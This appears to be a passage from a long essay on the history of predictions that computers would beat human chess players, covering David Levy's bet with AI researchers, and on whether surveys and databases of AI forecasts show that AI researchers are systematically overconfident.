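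The mean leaves out those who answered "never", including David Cahlander, who had helped connect the Northwestern program in Toronto and had operated it in Hamburg. Kaufman said 1995, close to Hsu's answer, and Levy said 2014.

The question did not specify whether it meant a single game or a match. Hyatt, who had taken part, said in the newsgroup that everyone had meant a match. Another participant, Don Wedding, guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Kasparov lost a slow game to Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost a match to it fifteen months later.

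All the forecasts about the champion are judged by that one match. It was level before the last game, so Kasparov would have won the match if he had won that game, and programs were not clearly ahead of the best players until about 2005. If 2005 were used as the date instead, the survey's mean would be exactly right, Thompson's forecast would also be right, and the forecasts that were too early would each be off by another eight years. The table therefore shows that a forecast of 2000 was better than one of 1967, but not that the Spracklens understood the problem better than Hyatt did in 1989.

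### Simon and Newell's original wording

Simon announced the oldest forecast in a speech that he and Newell had written for a 1957 operations research meeting, and they published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its prediction that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". William Rapaport, a computer scientist, left out the condition about the rules when he wrote to ask Simon for the source in 1998.

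In 1967 Mac Hack was losing most of its games to amateurs, so the rules were not what kept a computer from winning the title. Taken literally, the condition could still make the forecast correct, because FIDE does not let programs compete for its title.

Simon had very little evidence to go on and no series of results to extrapolate from. He told his audience that several computers knew the rudiments of chess, and Hsu and colleagues write that programmers could not get a machine to follow the rules of the game until 1958. Eleven years after Simon, McCarthy had a program with a tournament rating and chose an easier opponent than the world champion, so his smaller error is not surprising.

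In his reply in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the chess forecast and three other predictions from the speech "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. For chess, that description is hard to accept unless one ignores the date. A computer did what he expected, but it took forty years, four times as long as he had allowed.

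### Players who expected too little

Strong chess players made some of the worst underestimates of computer chess. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and senior master, wrote that a current program could win a game against a master only if the master made a once-in-a-year blunder, perhaps while drunk and playing fifty people at once. But Chess 4.5 already had a rating of 1722 that July, and a player with that rating can expect to score about six points in a hundred games against a master rated 2200. Two years later its successors beat Browne while he was playing 44 games at once, and then beat Levy in a one-on-one game.

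Kasparov's prediction failed even sooner. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way" and offered advice to any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Denker lost to Hitech eight months later, and Larsen lost to Deep Thought two months after that. A program had already beaten a grandmaster at blitz in 1977.

Kasparov then told Deep Thought's builders that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He reasoned, sensibly, that the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, as he had done against Deep Thought in 1989. Deep Blue later beat him while searching about a fifth as many positions a second.

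### Programmers with the same facts and different dates

Newborn and Thompson both knew that faster machines played better. Newborn had suggested that each doubling of speed added 100 rating points, and Thompson had measured the effect on Belle. Yet in 1982 Newborn expected a world champion program by 1987, while Thompson did not expect one until after 2002.

Predicting a date also requires estimating how much stronger the program must become and how quickly computers will speed up. Levy gave Bobby Fischer's rating at his retirement as 2780, which was 577 points above Belle's rating in 1983. By Newborn's rule, six doublings of computer speed would close that gap. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, or about ten doublings. At the 1984 ACM conference, according to the Computer History Museum, a panel could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

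Berliner changed from a pessimist to an optimist about computer chess. In 1974 he noted that programs had hardly improved since 1968, and took this as a sign that the usual kind of program was near its limit. By March 1989, Keene reported, he was "on record as predicting" that computers would outplay the world champion within four years. The wording is Keene's, so it is unclear whether Berliner meant winning a match or having a higher rating.

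Berliner had calculated that programs gained about 45 points a year. Deep Thought's rating was 2551 in November 1988, and Kasparov's record was equivalent to about 2900 on the US scale. At 45 points a year, a program would have closed that gap in the summer of 1996, later than Berliner had forecast. His forecast required almost twice that rate. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the ACM also allowed four years, even though Kasparov had just beaten the machine.

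Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to examine a billion positions a second, over 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought and enough to search about four ply deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that would raise the rating by 800 points to 3400, 500 above Kasparov's record.

Deep Blue arrived five years later than Hsu and colleagues had hoped and searched only 200 million positions a second. By the same arithmetic, that speed should have added about 620 rating points. Its performance in 1997 was about 2950 on the US scale, a gain of roughly 350, and some of this came from better evaluation. They had overestimated both the machine's speed and how many points the speed would add, but their predicted rating was so far above Kasparov's that the machine fell short of it and still won.

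*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), which records a conference panel, includes more cautious forecasts from two other researchers. One of them, Tony Marsland, thought the world champion would lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. These deadlines were generous enough to make his forecast safe. Kasparov lost a fast game to Chess Genius in 1994. Nobody has staged the 12-game match, but programs were strong enough to win one well before 2016, when his 25 years ran out.

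Jonathan Schaeffer expected that ordinary methods would not be enough to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He argued that anyone could easily set up a position that a program would not understand, even at 1,000 times the speed. Deep Blue won six years later at about 270 times Deep Thought's speed. Schaeffer may have been right about such positions, but a human opponent has to avoid tactical mistakes long enough to reach one during a game, which Levy had failed to do in London.

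Hyatt's forecast became less accurate as he learned more. In 1989 he had said 2000, but by March 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely. He had spent two years on how a program should judge an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn to stop it and no neighbouring pawn to protect it. Such a pawn can win the game or be lost, and the outcome often lies far beyond the program's search. In a tournament two weeks earlier, his program had tied up its pieces defending one and was lucky to draw. Hyatt also doubted that Deep Blue would reach a depth of 14 ply, and thought Kasparov could survive its tactics in any case. The weakness he had found was real, but a program could have it and still beat the champion.

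### McCarthy's second ten years

McCarthy made another ten-year forecast in June 1989, in the draft *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989). He thought it plausible that programs able to defeat the world champion under normal match conditions would exist within ten years, and that they would probably use special chess hardware. Deep Blue defeated the world champion eight years later, using 480 custom chips.

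In 1968 he had counted on a more intelligent kind of program. In 1989 he assumed only known techniques and the expected improvements in hardware, although he still disliked the approach. He also expected people to stay interested in human chess, just as they still watched foot races after the invention of cars. He expected players to use programs for analysis and training.

McCarthy also predicted, without giving a date, that radically new ideas would make search thousands or even millions of times more efficient. The tests of Stockfish 8 on an old Pentium support at least the lower figure.

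### Levy's changes of mind

Levy made more dated forecasts than any of the researchers he bet against. His respect for programs grew during the 1970s but did not last.

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | No program beats him within 10 years | Right |
| December 1973 | He would win even with 10 more years, to 1988 | Right |
| December 1973 | No program becomes an International Master before 2000 | Wrong in substance by about 11 years |
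| December 1973 | A computer world champion is science fiction | Wrong |
| 1979 | A computer will be world champion "in due course" | Right, but undated |
| 1979 | He can stay ahead for 5 more years | Right |
| About 1984 | A microcomputer beats Belle and Cray Blitz within 5 to 8 years | Probably right |
| November 1984 | A program beats a grandmaster in a tournament game within 10 years | Right, after 4 years |
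| 1986 | Programs reach the champion's level in 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | A program can beat the champion in 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Early 1996 | Kasparov can beat Deep Blue 6–0 | Wrong, 4–2 |

The three forecasts of 1973 come from an article in the magazine *Chess Life & Review*. Levy was right that he could hold out against programs until 1988, but only narrowly, because Deep Thought's rating passed his old one that November. He was more tentative about the International Master title, writing that he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn it before the turn of the century. No program did, because FIDE does not give its titles to programs, but Deep Thought was already playing better than most International Masters in 1988.

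Levy based these forecasts on the lack of conceptual progress over two decades, without taking the machines into account. In the interview excerpted by Afflictor, he recalled meeting people in 1972 who were writing a chess program in secret because their university would have accused them of wasting computer time. They could not enter it in a tournament without risking their positions. By 1979 he listed easier access to computers, the annual tournaments and the publicity from his own bet among the main causes of progress.

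A surprising piece sacrifice that Levy saw in Stockholm in 1974 began to change his mind, and the match in Toronto changed it further. In a 1980 book with Newborn, he wrote that Chess 4.7 was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" in 1968. By then he had turned down another ten-year bet and accepted a five-year one. He would probably have won the longer bet too, since Deep Thought did not play him until December 1989.

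Levy was confident that a machine would become champion partly because he wrongly predicted that computers would be at least a hundred thousand times faster within a decade. Deep Thought was only about 200 times as fast as Chess 4.7, and even Deep Blue, after eighteen years, was only about 55,000 times as fast. Levy was still right about the champion because programs needed much less extra speed than he imagined.

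Levy's most accurate predictions date from the mid-1980s. *Chess on Chips*, an article in a home computer magazine, reports his estimate that a microcomputer would defeat Belle and Cray Blitz within five to eight years. By 1990 chess computers sold in shops were playing at master level, as Belle had in 1983, so this forecast was at least close. In November 1984 he also predicted that within ten years fewer than 1% of computer owners would be able to beat the strongest home programs at their favourite game. He must have been right about chess, although nobody counted.

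In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), Levy extrapolated from the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and predicted 1994, as Phelps and Whitley report. Three years later, in the Edmonton survey, he predicted 2014. Shortly before Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue, he told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the opening game. Even a player with an 80% chance of winning each game would win all six only about a quarter of the time, so Levy was far too confident, however weak he thought Deep Blue was.

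Levy could also help make his forecasts about his own games come true by training for his matches and adapting his style to his opponents, but he had no such influence over when somebody else would lose.

### Horizon, expertise and measured trends

Errors in years were much smaller for the later forecasts, partly because a forecast made in 1989 could not be thirty years too early about something that happened in 1997. Comparing the actual wait with the predicted wait is fairer. The event Simon and Newell predicted took four times as long as they had allowed, Papert's about four times as long, and Newborn's three times. Berliner and Adams were out by a factor of about two, and Hsu and colleagues by about three. All these forecasts of success within five years were too early, even when the forecaster was building the machine.

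Expertise did not consistently make predictions more accurate. People who had worked closely with programs gave dates from 1987 to "never". Among strong players, Hearst, Kasparov and Levy all underestimated programs at some point, while Valvo and Kaufman expected a champion program too soon. Someone who knew a program well could see how fast it was improving, as Hsu did, or what it still could not do, as Hyatt did.

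Extrapolating from programs' ratings gave better predictions, at least from the mid-1980s. From Mac Hack in August 1968 to Hitech in October 1985, the best program gained about 46 points a year. At that rate, a program would have reached 2900, Kasparov's later record, in 2000. Starting from Deep Thought's rating in November 1988 and using the average gain up to then, 55 points a year, gives 1995. Both dates are within about three years of the actual event, as was Levy's own calculation, though lowering the target by 100 points would make each about two years earlier.

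Two bets described in the newsgroup discussion show how the trend could help. In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. Starting from Hitech's rating of 2233, that required a gain of only about 33 points a year. Edwards recalled that Hitech reached 2400 about a year before the deadline, although Berliner's figures show it already at 2405 in July 1988. Edwards then went double or nothing on a program reaching world champion status by the end of 1995. Starting from Deep Thought's rating, that required about 49 points a year, close to the usual pace, so the bet was much less certain. He lost it by less than a year and a half.

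The four researchers could not have used the ratings in this way. Mac Hack's first year suggested that a program would pass Levy by the early 1970s. But by 1974 the best rating had risen only from about 1440 to about 1600, or 28 points a year, and at that rate Levy would have lost around 2005. The first estimate was more than fifteen years too early and the second about fifteen years too late. The ratings became a useful guide only after programs had been playing in tournaments for well over a decade, and the bet was over by then.

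## Whether the bet shows that AI researchers are overconfident

The four researchers, who included some of the best-known people in AI, accepted even odds on something that happened eleven years too late for them. Whether this shows that AI researchers expect too much of their own field depends on how confident the four were and how well they represented their colleagues.

### What a bet at even odds implies

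Suppose a researcher gives a program a probability p of beating Levy in time. A £250 share wins £250 with probability p and loses £250 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value in pounds is

250p − 250(1 − p) = 250(2p − 1).

| Belief that a program will win | Expected value of a £250 share |
|---|---|
| 30% | −£100 |
| 50% | £0 |
| 90% | +£200 |

Someone who cared just about money would accept the bet only if they thought the program's chances were better than even. Accepting it doesn't show how much better they thought the chances were. McCarthy said he was sure, which sounds more like 90% than 55%, but he could have accepted the same terms at 55%.

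People also bet for reasons other than the money they expect to win. If taking part is worth b pounds to someone whether they win or lose, they will accept an even-odds bet of £250 whenever 250(2p − 1) + b is above zero, where p is the probability they give to winning. This means p must be above 0.5 − b/500. If b is £50, the threshold is 40%, and if b is £100, it is 30%. So a person who enjoyed the bet enough could sensibly take it while expecting to lose.

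There were reasons of this kind at the party in Edinburgh. Levy told the Computer History Museum that there was "alcohol all over the place". McCarthy had just lost a game to him and made a bold claim, and would have looked foolish backing down when Levy named a sum. The £250 also mattered less to an established professor than to Levy, for whom it was more than three months' pay. Publicity may have been another reason to bet. Levy found the bet very good for his career, and the researchers could expect it to draw attention to AI and give chess programmers a goal.

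But there is no record of any of the four giving such a reason. By Levy's account, McCarthy wrote after losing that he had expected an intelligent program to win, so his confidence was probably real. Michie almost certainly thought that a program would win. When he telephoned around 1974 to double his stake, there was no party, and he already had whatever publicity the bet could bring him. If he had thought a program had only a 30% chance, the extra £250 would have lost him another £100 on average and gained him little else.

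### Four bettors and one result

A lost bet does not prove that the forecast behind it was unreasonable. Someone who is rightly 60% sure will still be wrong 40% of the time. If four such people bet on four unrelated events, the chance that all four would lose is only about 2.6% (0.4^4), so four losses would be good evidence of overconfidence. But McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki bet on the same event, so they could only win or lose together. If each was rightly 60% sure, the chance that all four would lose was still 40%. If each was rightly 90% sure, it was 10%, so losing would be stronger evidence of overconfidence at that level, but it is still only one result.

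The researchers who bet against Levy did not form their opinions independently. Michie's eagerness had helped persuade McCarthy, and Papert and Kozdrowicki joined a bet that prominent researchers had already taken.

Levy also chose to ask people who had already told him they expected him to lose. He did not describe any researcher turning him down, and anyone who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him.

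This kind of selection can make an unbiased group look optimistic. If 100 researchers' estimates of a computer's chance of beating Levy were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the true chance were 50%, only the 50 or so researchers with estimates above 50% would accept even odds. Their average estimate would be 75%, so as a group they would be overconfident by 25 percentage points, even though the average of all 100 estimates would be correct.

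Some well-informed people did doubt that AI would advance quickly. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a 1961 panel discussion at which McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, that his cautious picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Shannon, who had started the work on computer chess, held a view close to Pierce's. Neither Pierce nor Shannon gave a date for human-level AI, so they do not appear in lists of dated forecasts.

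### McCarthy's caution about AI in general

McCarthy was much less certain about AI as a whole than about chess. In a 1972 letter from Stanford University, he told Michie that programs could probably become more intelligent than humans in every way, but that this might take five years or five hundred. He thought it required fundamental discoveries and might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He also thought researchers had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems yet.

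Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy giving a range like this before 1977, when a reporter quoted him as saying "five to 500 years". The letter shows that he held this view five years earlier, in the middle of the bet, but not what he thought in 1968. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy may have become more cautious in the years between, or he may have thought from the start that chess was a much easier problem.

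In the letter, McCarthy told Michie what he himself would say at a conference on the dangers of machine intelligence, which Michie attended in Italy that June. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the conference, argues that participants who said it was too early to discuss their work's effects on society were disingenuous, partly because they feared for their funding. McCarthy's letter also argued that policy on human-level AI could wait. A very wide range of dates helped that argument, just as a confident date helps someone asking for a grant. But he was privately advising a friend, and he gave reporters a similar range years later, so he probably believed it.

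### Michie's survey of 1972

The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from the same year. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported how many years 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field thought it would take before there was a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The results appear only as a graph. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) read five figures off this graph and give them as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

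| Years until human-level AI | Answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

Muehlhauser used a table from another 1973 publication and got nearly the same result: 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for longer.

About three in ten respondents therefore expected human-level AI by 1992, and they were clearly wrong. But the largest group chose the most distant option, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that respondents in almost all later surveys predicted a shorter wait, usually with a median of 30 to 40 years. In 2026, programs are better than most adults at many intellectual tasks and worse at others, so 2022 was not a wild guess, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it was too early.

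The survey is evidence against the idea that everyone in the field expected quick success. It is stronger evidence than the famous quotations from the period, because Grace counts 63 respondents and only eleven other known predictions from before 1980. The respondents still took the prospect of intelligent machines seriously. About half of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, while most of the others called it substantial.

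AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the survey's method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. With only five options, someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Respondents gave no probabilities, so their answers cannot show how sure they were. The survey also came four years after the bet and did not ask about chess. A respondent could have expected a program to beat Levy by 1978 and still thought human-level AI was fifty years away. McCarthy's letter suggests he may have held both views.

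Michie wrote in the same article that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop. About a year later he doubled his stake against Levy, so he evidently thought he could predict progress in computer chess, if not in machine intelligence generally.

### Later surveys

Later surveys do not show AI researchers always expecting human-level AI in about twenty years. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the workshop that gave AI its name, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of the 123 voters chose more than 50 years, 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, who had a reputation for early optimism.

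Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013 and asked for probabilities. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Such answers are much more informative than a bet on a single date because they let a researcher express uncertainty spanning more than fifty years.

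Selection affected this survey as well, because people who already believe that human-level AI is worth working on are more likely to answer a question about it, just as they are more likely to take a bet on it. Of the four groups invited, 65% of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek AI association. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050.

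### Collections of published forecasts

Another way to test for overconfidence is to collect published predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and, if they gave probabilities, the date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance.

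Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. The second is that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. They found some evidence for this, because 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, and 13 of the 33 others, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had time horizons much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs at predicting AI, and that people should be much more uncertain about any date.

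Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with forecasters sorted by field.

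| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Ordinary AI researchers were much less likely than futurists to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, which undermines the use of the database as evidence against AI researchers in particular. However, each group is small, so the percentages are rough.

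AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same database, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey results and entries that were not really about general AI. The early predictions in this version look more optimistic. All six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 64 (0.5^6 = 1.6%).

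But these were all public statements, and people who expect something exciting are more likely to make one. When AI Impacts compared published forecasts with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were about ten years later. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons for the gap: optimists are more likely to become experts in the field, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The first would make researchers as a group too optimistic, while the second would only make them look that way. The bet has the same problem, because Levy's opponents became famous for their forecast and the researchers who expected him to win are largely forgotten.

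The database also contains an unusual mix of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

Any collection of this kind has a further bias, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take three hundred years could be as badly wrong as someone who said it would arrive by 1985, but nobody can show this until it arrives. The list of known failures will therefore look optimistic however good or bad the forecasters were. Chess is a fairer test because the event has happened, and its record includes several forecasts that were much too late, some by leading programmers and players.

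### How optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser read many early forecasts in their original texts and thought that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Levy's opponents made their bets in that period, though Michie increased his later. Some forecasts from those years were as bold as their reputation. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for such machines to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Minsky expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

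Later writers exaggerated other forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and some of his colleagues complained of invented quotations in the article, which also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he added that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some that needed problem solving or personal contact.

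By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and they rarely gave dates for human-level AI. In 1984 senior AI scientists publicly warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Muehlhauser's evidence suggests that prominent founders of the field were too optimistic for about fifteen years but then learned from it, so their bias was not permanent. He acknowledged that his search was not systematic, and he may have missed sceptics who published little.

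### Forecasts that have come due

Recent forecasts are a better test of whether the optimism lasted, because some of their dates have passed. Future Timeline (2017) summarised a survey that asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at particular tasks. The researchers expected this by 2024 for translation, 2026 for high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery.

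The researchers were too pessimistic about essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 language models were writing school essays good enough to earn high marks, about three years ahead of the forecast. The date for translation was roughly right for everyday text. Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, but on few routes, so the forecast for truck driving could still prove too early. The other dates are too far away to judge. The results for essays and translation do not fit a lasting bias towards optimism, but they are too few to show that researchers have become too cautious.

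The same researchers gave very different answers to similar survey questions. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but put the automation of all human jobs 120 years away. A machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 75-year gap shows how much the wording affected their answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a later survey, asked some of these researchers again and found that their combined date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, while several of their dates for nearer milestones had become earlier. The group was small, and the fourteen-year shift was not statistically significant. In *2062*, Walsh (2025) still used 2062 as the median date by which experts expected machines to match human cognitive abilities, a much less confident forecast than those of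 the 1960s.

### Bias or bad timing

The bet suggests only that a few people were overconfident at a particular time. At least McCarthy, Papert and Michie seem to have put their chances of winning well above 50%, and the best program played far below Levy's level when McCarthy and Papert made their bets. Michie raised his stake after several years of slow progress, which is harder to excuse than his original bet. Other founders of AI also made overconfident public forecasts.

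A more generous reading is that the researchers were right about what would happen and wrong only about when. They deserve some credit for this, because many people at the time, including Levy, doubted that computers would ever play chess at the highest level. But McCarthy's forecast could be proven wrong only because it had a date, and he missed that date by eleven years, so he cannot claim to have been right all along.

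Armstrong and Sotala help explain the mistake by distinguishing progress through "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress through insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but they have little idea when someone will have a new insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, whose age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close.

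McCarthy expected a program to beat Levy through a new insight, but his 1972 letter shows that he thought nobody could predict when such discoveries would come. By his own reasoning, he should have been unsure about the bet's ten-year deadline too. Programs eventually beat Levy mostly through incremental work, which may be why McCarthy's second ten-year forecast, based on known methods and better hardware, turned out right.
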